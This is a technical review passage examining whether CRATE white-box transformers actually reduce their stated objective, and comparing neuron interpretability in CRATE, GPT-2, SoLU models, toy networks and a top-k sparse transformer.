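| Weighted update | 1.93, 1.66, −0.84 | 1.051 |
| Plain addition | 3.86, 3.32, −1.69 | 1.697 |

The weighted update goes in the right direction but achieves only about a fifteenth of the exact step's reduction, while plain addition goes in the wrong direction.

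The weighted update can also raise the rate instead of lowering it. If two tokens have coordinates 2 and 0.1, the update moves them to 1.98 and 0.62, and the rate rises from 0.806 to 0.834 because averaging pulls the small token toward the large one. The derivation excludes this case by assuming that every token has length 1. With coordinates of 1 and 0.1, which that assumption allows, the rate falls from 0.349 to 0.313. Yu and colleagues consider equal lengths a natural assumption because CRATE applies layer normalization. They add that the normalization also has trained offsets and scales, so the assumption describes the network at the start of training.

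Normalization also weakens the objection to plain addition. In the table, plain addition gives exactly twice the result of the weighted update. The full model normalizes each token before the ISTA step, which removes that factor, so the ISTA step would receive nearly the same tokens either way. Plain addition raises the rate here because it makes the tokens longer. The attention-only test doesn't include normalization, so it cannot separate growth in length from spreading out.

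In the working CRATE, training could also turn the outward push into a pull, because the free matrix W can have any sign and size. The argument about the missing term therefore applies strictly only to the literal version, CRATE-C.

### Measurements on whole networks

Both groups also measured complete networks, with the ISTA half included, and their results seem to conflict.

Hu and colleagues tracked the whole objective with its sign reversed, Rᶜ + λ‖Z‖₀ − R, so that lower is better. They trained CRATE and its variants on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. In networks with random starting weights, the reversed objective fell almost steadily over the first nine layers and rose in the last three. Training then raised it at every layer, except in the last few layers of CRATE-C. Their explanation is that an untrained network compresses too much and discards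 information the classifier needs, so training reduces the compression to recover that information.

Yu and colleagues measured two of the terms separately on ImageNet-1K, averaging over 1,000 images. They computed Rᶜ after each attention step and the share of nonzero entries after each ISTA step. In trained networks, both fell from layer to layer in most cases. Untrained networks were much worse at reducing them.

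| Experiment | Quantity | Weights | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, attention only | Rᶜ before and after each step | Random | Random numbers | Rises in every layer |
| Hu and colleagues, full model | Reversed objective after each layer | Random, then during training | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Falls for nine layers at the start; training raises it |
| Yu and colleagues, full model | Rᶜ and share of nonzero entries, separately | Untrained to fully trained | ImageNet-1K | Both mostly fall; training strengthens this |

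The initial fall in the reversed objective does not show that the attention step compresses anything, because the objective also includes the effect of the ISTA step on sparsity. A table of 196 tokens with 384 channels has 75,264 entries. With λ at 0.1, as in this experiment, setting another 1% of the entries to zero lowers the reversed objective by about 75, even if the coding rates stay the same. The curves also had much the same shape in a variant that subtracts the attention output instead of adding it, so the fall can't be evidence that adding the output compresses the tokens.

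The falling Rᶜ in trained networks is better evidence, since it isolates the right term. But Rᶜ is measured after each layer's attention step, so between one measurement and the next the tokens also pass through an ISTA step, and the second measurement uses different subspaces. Rᶜ could therefore fall from layer to layer even if every attention step raised it, either because the ISTA steps lower it or because later subspaces fit their tokens better. Hu and colleagues suspect that the ReLU in the ISTA step does some of the compressing.

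The two groups' findings about training may also be compatible. The reversed objective includes −R, so it falls as the tokens as a whole spread out, while the separate measurements leave R out. Yu and colleagues observed that the tokens came closer to lying in only a few dimensions in deeper layers, which tends to lower R. If training has a similar effect, the reversed objective could rise even as Rᶜ and the share of nonzero entries both fall. This is only a possible explanation, because the networks and datasets also differed.

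A direct test of CRATE would compare Rᶜ before and after each attention step in a trained network, using normalized tokens and the same subspaces for both measurements. Neither group's layer-by-layer curves show this comparison.

### Faithful versions and accurate versions

If the objective is the reason CRATE works, versions that follow it more closely should perform better. Hu and colleagues trained several versions that differ only in how they apply the attention results to the tokens. One, CRATE-N (for "negative"), subtracts the results, which should lower Rᶜ.

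| Version | Return of the attention results | Weights (millions) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | Through U, added | 3.94 | 76.87% | 43.40% |
| CRATE-Fix | Through a fixed random matrix, added | 3.94 | 80.73% | – |
| CRATE-N | Through U, subtracted | 3.94 | 81.52% | 55.11% |
| CRATE-Identity | Directly, added | 3.94 | 83.18% | – |
| CRATE-T | Through U transposed, added | 3.94 | 85.49% | 60.59% |
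| CRATE | Through trained W, added | 5.71 | 86.67% | 62.40% |

Changing the sign improves accuracy by almost 5 points on CIFAR-10 and almost 12 on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues take this to suggest that following the objective more faithfully helps.

The other rows make that reading doubtful. Replacing U with a fixed random matrix recovers most of the same improvement on CIFAR-10, though the derivation gives no reason to use one. Removing the return matrix works better than correcting the sign. Using the transpose works better still and comes within about a point of the working CRATE on CIFAR-10 without extra weights, but it sends each head's results in directions that have no role in the derivation. In their conference slides, Hu and colleagues concluded that a "more faithful instantiation does not necessarily give a better model".

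The literal version may perform worse because each head reads from one subspace and adds its result back into the same one, so attention alone can hardly move information between subspaces. A random matrix, the identity, the transpose and W all remove this restriction. But CRATE-N keeps it and still improves on the literal version, so the restriction can't be the full explanation.

CRATE-N also departs from the exact gradient step. Yu and colleagues point out that the gradient for each token is approximately what remains after predicting that token from the others. Gradient descent therefore removes some of what is specific to a token and makes similar tokens more alike. CRATE-N subtracts an average of similar tokens, which removes what they have in common. Both can lower Rᶜ, but they keep different information. So even a layer that lowers its stated objective may do so by a different computation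 from the one in the derivation.

### The objective as a predictor

The study's most favorable result for CRATE concerns generalization, or how well a network does on data it wasn't trained on. Hu and colleagues trained 64 models on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of four versions (CRATE-C, CRATE-N, CRATE-T and CRATE), two widths, two batch sizes, two learning rates and two rates of dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training. They stopped each model when its training loss reached 0.01 and measured the gap between its loss on new images and on the training images. They checked whether models with a lower reversed objective, averaged over the layers, had smaller gaps.

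They used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and around 0 if they are unrelated. They reported the two widths separately. Among the 32 models with 384 channels, the objective scored 0.445, higher than all 22 rival measures. Many of the rivals, including several based on the size of the weights, had negative scores.

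The objective has only a small lead over its best rival, the inverse of the margin, which reflects how narrowly a model chooses the correct class over the alternatives and scored 0.415. Ignoring ties, the objective ranks about 72% of the pairs correctly and the inverse margin about 71%, a difference of some seven pairs out of 496. Among the models with 768 channels, the objective scored 0.407, and the best rival, which measures how little the loss changes when the weights are disturbed, scored 0.337. But on a second statistic for these same models, which averages the correlations for one training setting at a time, that rival scored 0.409 and the objective 0.313.

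In these small models, the objective therefore predicts generalization at least about as well as established measures. Hu and colleagues caution that the result covers only the CRATE family. The objective is not properly defined for a standard transformer, whose heads have no single Uₖ.

The correlation between the objective and generalization is a reason to take the objective seriously, but it doesn't show what the layers do. A quantity can predict how well a network generalizes even if no layer acts to reduce it. The correlation is also consistent with the finding that training raises the reversed objective, because the correlation compares different trained networks, while the finding compares the same network at different points in training.

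### Other unrolled networks

The same question arises for any unrolled network. In *Learning to optimize*, a tutorial on using machine learning to solve optimization problems, Chen, Liu and Yin (2024) explain that unrolling is meant to produce acceptably accurate solutions much faster than a traditional algorithm does. In a typical setup, the training examples are problems with known solutions, and the loss compares the network's output with those solutions but doesn't measure how the intermediate layers reach that output.

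For example, suppose a two-layer network is meant to minimize ½x² + 2y², which has its minimum at (0, 0). Each layer takes one gradient step with a trained step size. If the step sizes are 1 and then ¼, the first layer moves the point (1, 1) to (0, −3), which raises the objective from 2.5 to 18, and the second layer moves it exactly to the minimum. If the step sizes are ¼ and then 1, the first layer moves (1, 1) to (0.75, 0), which lowers the objective to about 0.28, and the second layer again reaches the minimum.

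Both networks give the exact answer from every starting point, so a loss on the final output cannot distinguish them. Every layer in both is an exact gradient step on a known objective, but each layer improves on the one before only in the second network. Someone who read the first network's middle activations as an approximate answer would be badly misled.

Layers that steadily lower the objective on problems like those in training may not do so on unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues describe the trained networks as finding "shortcuts" for problems that resemble the training examples, and warn against expecting any such method to work well on all problems.

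An obvious remedy is to include the intermediate layers in training, for example by adding a penalty whenever a layer raises the objective. In the two-layer example, this would select the second network without reducing accuracy. This remedy is harder to apply to CRATE, whose layers do not share a single objective.

Hu and colleagues tried something close to this. They added the reversed objective to the training loss, which rewards low values instead of forbidding increases. They also blocked its gradient from reaching earlier layers, so that each layer had to improve its own value. Penalizing every layer at once took too much computation, so they mostly applied the penalty to the last layer. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 76.87% to 77.61% for CRATE-C, but only from 86.67% to 86.79% for the working CRATE, or 12 more correct out of 10,000 test images. Applying the penalty to the second layer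 instead brought CRATE to 87.03%, while choosing a layer at random during training reduced accuracy in all four versions. These comparisons measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the penalty made the layers compress more from one step to the next.

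## What the neurons of the derived language model respond to

Even if CRATE's layers do not follow its derivation closely, the design might make individual neurons easier to understand. Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, tested this by rebuilding CRATE as a language model. They measured how well a short description of a neuron predicts when the neuron fires, and compared the results with an ordinary transformer's.

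### The matched models

Bai and Ma trained CRATE models with 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 layers to predict the next token on the Pile, a large public collection of text. For each, they trained a counterpart with the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 transformer. Both models in a pair had the same number of layers, channels and neurons, from 512 neurons per layer in the smallest models to 3,072 in the largest. CRATE has fewer weights (81.2 million versus 123.6 million at 12 layers) because it reuses one matrix in places where GPT-2 trains separate ones.

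CRATE's neurons here are the entries of the sparse code A, as in CRATE-α, and GPT-2's are the hidden neurons of its MLP. GPT-2 adds the MLP's output to the token, so its neurons supply only a change, whereas this CRATE replaces the token with DA, so its neurons carry everything that reaches the next layer. Although CRATE was designed for sparsity, its neurons were active more often than GPT-2's. Bai and Ma reply that GPT-2's full representation, the residual stream, is not sparse at all, but they scored the MLP's neurons.

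### Explain and simulate

The scoring method comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). Bai and Ma applied it as follows:

1. Run the network on 8,000 passages of text and record each neuron's activation at every token.
2. Show a language model, Mistral-7B, some excerpts that activate the neuron strongly, along with the activations, and ask what they have in common.
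3. Give a second model, LLaMA-2-7B, only this description and some text, and have it predict the neuron's activation at each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and true activations, then average over neurons.

A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and 0 means they are no help. Suppose a neuron fires only on the "0" in "was 95 % CI 0 .50", with true activations of 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0. The description "the zero that opens a confidence interval" could yield these same numbers and score 1. The description "medical statistics" might yield 0, 5, 5, 10, 5 and 5, which have a correlation of 0 with the true activations, even though the topic is right.

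The result also depends on which text the second model is given. Bai and Ma used three versions of the metric. The random-only metric uses five random excerpts of 64 tokens. Top-and-random adds the five excerpts that activate the neuron most. The Anthropic metric follows *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) and uses eight-token excerpts drawn from across the neuron's range of activation. Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when judged only by their strongest activations.

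### The scores

The table gives the correlations multiplied by 100. For the two largest sizes, the averages omit the last layer, which Bai and Ma considered too specialized for the training task.

| Layers | Random-only: CRATE | GPT-2 | Top-and-random: CRATE | GPT-2 | Anthropic: CRATE | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 10.1 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 6.95 | 1.95 | 8.05 | 4.2 | 11.35 | 10.2 |
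| 3 | 8.43 | 1.37 | 9.1 | 3.57 | 11.23 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 6.36 | 3.14 | 7.96 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 8.52 |
| 12 | 5.12 | 2.67 | 6.8 | 6.34 | 8.88 | 8.65 |

CRATE scores higher than GPT-2 on all three metrics at every size except one layer, where GPT-2 scores higher on all three. The paper's headline figure, a relative improvement of up to 103%, is the random-only result at six layers. By the same calculation, the improvement at three layers would be over 500%, mostly because GPT-2's score there is so close to zero. At 12 layers, CRATE's random-only score is still nearly twice GPT-2's, but the two models score almost the same on the other two metrics.

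CRATE's scores also vary less across layers than GPT-2's. In the six-layer models, GPT-2's top-and-random score falls from 13.7 in the first layer to 0.6 in the fourth, while CRATE's stays between 5.7 and 10.5.

The random-only metric, which gives CRATE its clearest lead, may favor neurons that fire often. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out that scoring on random text probably underrates sparser features, because they fire less in any given excerpt. GPT-2's neurons are sparser than CRATE's, so some of CRATE's lead may come from how often its neurons fire rather than how well the descriptions fit.

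CRATE's lead also depends on the simulator. When Bai and Ma replaced LLaMA-2-7B with a version ten times larger, CRATE's top-and-random lead at two layers shrank from 3.4 points (7.75 against 4.35) to 0.15 (7.25 against 7.1). At six layers the lead remained, at about 8.3 against 5.6. Changing the model that writes the descriptions made little difference.

### What a correlation of 0.06 means

For a single neuron, a correlation of 0.064 means that the predictions account for about 0.4% of the variation in its activation. Scores this low don't support the claim that the average CRATE neuron has been understood. At most, they show that the descriptions of CRATE's neurons, though still poor, are slightly better than those of GPT-2's.

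A low score can come from a poor description, so it does not show that a neuron is meaningless. One GPT-2 neuron in the paper's appendix scored −0.32 with a vague description about genetic and statistical data. Yet most of the short excerpts that activate it most strongly contain "95% CI" followed by a decimal that begins with zero, which looks like a fairly specific pattern. A CRATE neuron scored 0.44 with a description that mentions carbohydrate metabolism and cancer cells, although nearly all of the excerpts that activate it most strongly contain "overexpression" or "overexpressed".

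An average score also doesn't show how well the best descriptions fit. When OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of a larger GPT-2, the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, but over 1,000 reached 0.8. Neurons can be useful units of analysis even if short descriptions fit them badly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 MLP neurons in an ordinary language model are enough to control its behavior on a test of subject-verb agreement.

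A description can also score high when it is too broad, such as "animals" for a neuron that fires only on dogs. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested scoring methods for this problem by adding random false labels to correct descriptions and counting how often the score dropped. With uniformly sampled inputs, correlation dropped in over 99% of cases. With top-and-random sampling, it dropped in only 60%, because the neuron fires strongly on half of the test inputs, leaving few that could expose the error. A rank-based version of correlation, like the one Bricken and colleagues used, did no better.

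That makes random-only the most sound of Bai and Ma's three metrics in principle. But five excerpts contain only 320 tokens, so a neuron that responds to something rare may not fire on any of them.

All three metrics test only when a neuron fires. As OpenAI noted, a neuron that activates on periods could help predict a capital letter or count sentences, and its score would be the same. According to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), even OpenAI's highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates and identified little or no causal effect. Bai and Ma tested effects by switching on individual CRATE neurons and recording which next tokens became more likely. The examples they show fit the descriptions, but they did not score this test across neurons.

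### Weaker predictions and fewer weights

CRATE predicts text worse than GPT-2. The loss in this table is the average negative log of the probability the model gives the correct next token, so lower is better.

| Layers | CRATE loss | GPT-2 loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.06 | 3.83 |
| 2 | 3.55 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 3.46 | 3.11 |

A three-layer CRATE typically gives the correct token about 30% less probability than a three-layer GPT-2 does, and it does worse than even a two-layer GPT-2. Bai and Ma suggest that CRATE's worse performance may come from forcing the activations to be sparse.

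CRATE's neurons might be easier to describe only because it is a weaker model. To check this, Bai and Ma scored the 12-layer CRATE halfway through training and again at the end. Its loss fell from 2.38 to 2.29 while its top-and-random score rose from 6.6 to 6.8, so its neurons did not become harder to describe as its predictions improved. Bai and Ma also report that the two-layer CRATE beats the one-layer version on both prediction and interpretability.

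This is only partly reassuring, because the two checkpoints differ little and CRATE's scores fall on all three metrics as its depth increases from three layers to 12. Bai and Ma don't report a comparison between CRATE and a GPT-2 stopped early at the same loss, which would be a stronger control.

They control better for the number of weights by comparing the 12-layer CRATE with the six-layer GPT-2, which both have about 81 million. CRATE scores higher on all three metrics (5.12 against 3.14, 6.8 against 5.4, and 8.88 against 8.52). The models differ in depth, but having fewer weights can't explain CRATE's higher scores here.

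### Sparse autoencoders on CRATE

If each CRATE neuron already represented one feature, a sparse autoencoder would have little left to separate. Bai and Ma trained autoencoders on the one-, two- and three-layer versions of CRATE and GPT-2, then scored the resulting features the same way they had scored the neurons. The Anthropic metric rose by 34.8 on CRATE, nearly as much as the 38.1 on GPT-2. The top-and-random metric, which uses longer excerpts, fell by 10.2 on CRATE but rose by 6.5 on GPT-2.

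These figures look enormous beside scores of around 10, but they are sums over six layers. The paper's layer-by-layer scores add up to exactly the two CRATE figures, so CRATE's average change per layer was a gain of 5.8 and a loss of 1.7. (For GPT-2's top-and-random score, the same addition gives a rise of 8.2 instead of 6.5.) The averages per layer are more informative:

| Model | Top-and-random: neurons | Autoencoder features | Anthropic: neurons | Autoencoder features |
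|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE | 7.9 | 6.2 | 11.1 | 16.9 |
| GPT-2 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 16.7 |

The autoencoders' features score almost the same whichever model they come from. CRATE's neurons score higher to begin with, so CRATE gains less from the autoencoder on one metric and loses on the other. Bai and Ma still argue that the smaller improvement is evidence that CRATE has the better representation.

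One explanation is that CRATE's neurons still hold features in superposition, and the autoencoder separates them. Text probably contains far more features than the 512 neurons per layer of these small models. Bricken and colleagues had found polysemantic neurons even in networks where only one neuron could be active at a time. On this view, both autoencoders recover much the same features because both models learned from the same text. Bai and Ma attribute the autoencoder features' poor top-and-random scores to their extreme sparsity. In GPT-2's case, nearly 99% of the activations are zero.

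Alternatively, the Anthropic metric may reward sparsity itself. In an eight-token excerpt, a very sparse feature is often nonzero on only one or two tokens, so a simulator can score well by picking out the most distinctive token. The final scores would then be similar because the autoencoders are similarly sparse, and would reveal little about either language model.

Research on ordinary transformers somewhat supports this second reading. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed either the feature directions or the activation patterns of autoencoders at random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders often score about as well on a transformer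 with random weights as on a trained one. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled their model's weights and read through the resulting features themselves. They could make sense of hardly any except those that responded to a single token, so human readers may notice a difference that doesn't show up in the automatic scores.

But sparsity alone does not seem to be enough. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) made the neurons of an ordinary model, Gemma 2 9B, sparse by keeping only the 32 most active on each token. They asked a language model whether marked tokens fitted a neuron's description, a test on which random descriptions score 0.51. The sparse neurons scored 0.62 and the features of a trained autoencoder scored 0.76. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sparse neurons scored 0.55 and trained features scored 0.81. An untrained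 autoencoder on Gemma did at least as well as Llama's sparse neurons.

The same experiment on CRATE would do much to decide between the two readings. Researchers could keep only the strongest activations on each token until CRATE's neurons were as sparse as the autoencoder's features, and apply the Anthropic metric again. If the scores rose by about 5.8 per layer, sparsity would explain the gain. If they barely changed, the autoencoder would be adding something else, and its features would still have to score higher than those of autoencoders trained on a CRATE with shuffled weights.

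A test for superposition itself should not depend on written descriptions. It could, for example, use text already labeled by language, topic or format, look for CRATE neurons that respond to several unrelated labels, and check whether the autoencoder assigns those labels to separate features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) shows that labels can help with such tests. On two sets of labeled photographs, one of its scores fell almost to zero for untrained autoencoders and for random activations.

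Nobody appears to have run either experiment on CRATE. Bai and Ma presented their paper at a conference in March 2025, and it still seems to be the only test of what a CRATE language model's neurons respond to.

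## Networks designed to keep few neurons active

CRATE's objective penalizes nonzero entries, yet its neurons fire more often than GPT-2's. Other designers have aimed at activation sparsity more directly. SoLU, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, shrinks small activations. The top-k Sparse Transformer, from 2026, keeps a fixed number of activations and sets the rest to zero. The designers of both hope that if only a few neurons can fire on an input, each will have to stand for something specific.

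### How SoLU favors a few large activations

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed one operator in an ordinary transformer. They replaced the MLP's activation function with

SoLU(x) = x * softmax(x)

Here x is the list of values entering the layer's neurons, and * multiplies each value by its softmax weight. These weights grow exponentially with the values, so the largest values get nearly all the weight and keep most of their size, while the rest shrink toward zero.

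For example, the vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. SoLU turns the first into (3.79, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. A feature that lies along one neuron keeps almost all its strength, while a feature spread over four neurons loses three quarters of it. This difference should push training to line features up with neurons.

To test this, the researchers trained pairs of language models, with and without SoLU, ranging from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion weights). Some of them judged 60 neurons from each model at five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two looking at about 20 passages on which it fired strongly, and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of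 interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer models, the share was 33% without SoLU and 42% with it, a difference of about five neurons out of 60. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the gain was smaller there, but suggested that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer to recognize.

One neuron in the one-layer SoLU model fired on base64, a code that writes data as random-looking letters and digits, and made the model more likely to predict mixed-case strings next. Larger models had separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. The researchers had made almost no progress in understanding the earliest MLP layers of ordinary models, but they easily understood many of the neurons in those layers of SoLU models.

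### How normalization brings the small activations back

Models with SoLU alone predicted text only about as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The researchers then added a layer normalization straight after SoLU, which brought performance back to within the equivalent of a 5% difference in model size. They still interpreted the activations from before the normalization.

Layer normalization divides by the standard deviation, so it gives every vector of activations the same length, however small the vector was before. The table shows the effect on two features in a layer of four neurons, leaving out the trained rescaling. Feature A lies along the first neuron, and feature B is weaker and spread over the second and third.

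| Features present | Before SoLU | After SoLU | After normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| B | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.37, 0.37, 0) | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |
| A and B | (4, 1, 1, 0) | (3.58, 0.04, 0.04, 0) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.57, −0.60) |

Someone reading the neurons after SoLU sees activations of 3.79 for A and 0.37 for B, and might dismiss B as noise. But the next set of weights receives the normalized activations, where A and B have the same vector length when each occurs alone. B is almost lost only when A is also present. Elhage and colleagues suspected that in real SoLU models, too, features aligned with neurons dominate whenever they occur, and features spread over many neurons come through when no aligned feature is present.

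They also pointed out that the softmax's denominator has no effect on the final output. It divides every activation in the layer by the same number, and the normalization that follows removes any such factor. A model that computes x * exp(x) and then normalizes therefore computes the same function as the SoLU model. The denominator changes only the size of the activations that researchers see before the normalization.

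An informal check supported this suspicion. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word after the normalization. The sorting was not blind, so the result could be biased, though the effect was large.

The paper calls SoLU a "double-edged sword" because the features in the small activations are probably essential to performance and arguably harder to study than in an ordinary model. Looking only at the SoLU activations could easily give "a false sense that one understands all the features". The researchers still considered SoLU an improvement, since they understood many more features than before. The model also performed well again once it could store overlapping features, which they took as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition.

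Their interpretability test could not have detected the hidden features, because it showed the judges only strong activations. In a later note, they were more pessimistic about the test, especially for designs that push large activations toward a single meaning. The rise from 35% to 60% therefore reflects how neurons behave when they fire strongly, and may reflect little of their weaker activity.

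### Why sparse activations can still be polysemantic

Limiting how many neurons fire at once does not limit how many different features can make one neuron fire. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and represents 10,000 useful features, each with a single neuron. The average neuron then represents ten features, even if only one neuron fires at a time. The network could instead represent only 1,000 of the features, one per neuron, but its predictions would be less accurate.

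Features that rarely occur together can share a neuron with little confusion. If a neuron fires on both chess notation and recipes, for example, other neurons can show which kind of text it is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, suggests that frequent or safety-critical features may need directions with less interference from other features.

Features can also end up sharing a neuron by accident, as Lecomte and colleagues showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024). Their toy network has at least as many neurons as features, and its training penalizes activations. The penalty concentrates each feature on a single neuron, usually the one most strongly connected to it at the start of training. With m neurons, any two features end up on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If their weights have the same sign, the features interfere and training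 removes one from the neuron. If the signs are opposite, ReLU can separate the features, so training can leave both there.

With n features and m neurons, this leaves about n²/(4m) neurons shared between features. For 256 features, that is 64 in a layer of 256 neurons and four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range roughly matched the formula. The sparsity penalty contributes to this sharing because it gathers each feature onto one neuron. However, every training input contained only one feature. If features sometimes occurred together, sharing would cause errors, and training might separate them.

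### Toy models with one meaning per neuron

Researchers can also use this sensitivity to the start of training to make neurons monosemantic. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, randomly compressed 512 features into 64 numbers and trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover the features. Each input contained about eight features. The researchers called a neuron monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response to all the features, each presented alone.

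Networks trained at different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same error with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 508 of the 512 features had at least one monosemantic neuron. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. In this task, a network could be easy to read without performing any worse, so its performance could not be used to tell whether it was easy to read.

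The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A negative bias works like the constant that ISTA subtracts before its ReLU. It keeps weak interference from other features below the threshold, so the neuron responds only to its own feature. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with biases of about −1. At first no neuron fired and the network could not learn, so they let the biases shrink slowly toward zero until neurons began to respond. This produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate, with about the same error as before. The method worked about as well as the best network they trained with a penalty on activations.

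Even these networks kept 65 neurons that responded to most features, one more than the 64 numbers in the input. The researchers worked out that these neurons mainly compute a linear correction that adjusts the confidence of the network's output, but could not explain the neurons of the highly polysemantic networks.

The method also needs enough neurons. Starting from negative biases slightly increased the error in networks with 256 to 512 neurons and slightly reduced it in networks with more than 512, which was the number of features. Monosemantic neurons almost disappeared once a typical input contained about twice as many features as it had numbers. Nobody knows how many features a language model needs, so designers can't know in advance how wide to make its layers.

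### Eight neurons out of 8,192

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, combined very wide layers with a strict limit on activity. Each MLP layer computes

V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

where V_in and V_out are weight matrices and TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the others to zero. Their main model has five layers of 8,192 neurons and lets eight neurons per layer fire on each token. The other 8,184 contribute exactly nothing, so a later normalization cannot bring them back as it does with SoLU.

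They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Across 35 models of different widths and limits, they found that lowering the limit from 64 active neurons to eight reduced performance by about as much as a layer 2.3 times wider would recover. The main model predicts text as well as a dense model (one without a limit) with 1,024 neurons per layer, but needs eight times as many neurons to do so.

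To score the neurons, GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, described each of 100 randomly chosen neurons based on the contexts that activated it most. It then used only that description to sort 20 new examples, ten on which the neuron fired and ten on which it did not.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active on each token | Share sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | – | 0.500 |
| Dense, narrow | 256 | No limit | 0.565 |
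| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The equal-width model shows that extra neurons alone explain only a small part of the improvement. Applying the limit during training also seems to matter. When Paulo and colleagues kept only the most active neurons of ordinary, already trained models, the best score on a similar test was 0.62. The models and texts differed, so the two results are not a controlled comparison.

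The test mostly covers strong activations, because the active examples were chosen in proportion to activation strength. Korznikov and colleagues also looked at weaker activations for 20 neurons and judged that all 20 responded to a specific concept. One neuron fires most strongly when a character learns a lesson, and at a tenth of its peak strength it fires on phrases such as "learned their lesson". Another fires most strongly on the colon or dash before a surprise is revealed ("she saw something strange – a lit fire"). At a tenth of its peak strength, it fires on words such as "it" and "that" in passages without that punctuation, so the description fits its strong activations better than its weak ones.

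### Small circuits and a compressed layer

Because so few neurons were active, the researchers could trace individual predictions by searching for a small set of neurons that could reproduce each one with every other MLP neuron set to zero. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 96% of its original probability. Some responded to recent words such as "something", some responded to the character's hunger, and others made verbs or "eat" itself more likely. Forcing a neuron that responded to hunger to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

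They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. For 15 of the 16 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reach 95% of the original probability, with a median of 12. The model has 40,960 MLP neurons, but only 40 can fire on each token, so a ten-word prompt produces about 400 nonzero activations to choose from. The circuits also leave out attention, which continued to move information between tokens while the other neurons were off.

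A set of neurons can be enough for a prediction without being necessary for it. After "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons alone reproduced 96% of the probability of "mirror". When the researchers removed those three, the model still gave "mirror" 91% of its original probability, so other neurons must support the same word. For most prompts the circuits mattered more, and removing 20 neurons typically reduced the probability to about an eighth of its original value.

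Researchers can also use the sparse layer to watch polysemanticity appear. Korznikov and colleagues used distillation, training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse model's middle layer. They then recorded which dense neurons were active when each sparse neuron fired. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of a sparse neuron's total, and about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a dense neuron's. One dense neuron combined four unrelated functions, including predicting body parts after "own" and time expressions after "upon".

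The figure of 150 mostly follows from the figure of 20. There are eight sparse neurons for every dense one, so if each sparse neuron uses 20 dense neurons, the average dense neuron must be used by 160 sparse ones. The figure of 20 is more informative, because the same information could have been spread across many more of the 1,024 dense neurons. It fits the superposition account and comes from features that a model learned from text, whereas earlier tests used features that researchers had invented.

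The sparse layer's output is always a sum of at most eight known directions, so it can also be used to test how well other methods recover those directions. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on that output, with the correct number of directions and the correct limit on how many to use at once. Its directions still had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709.

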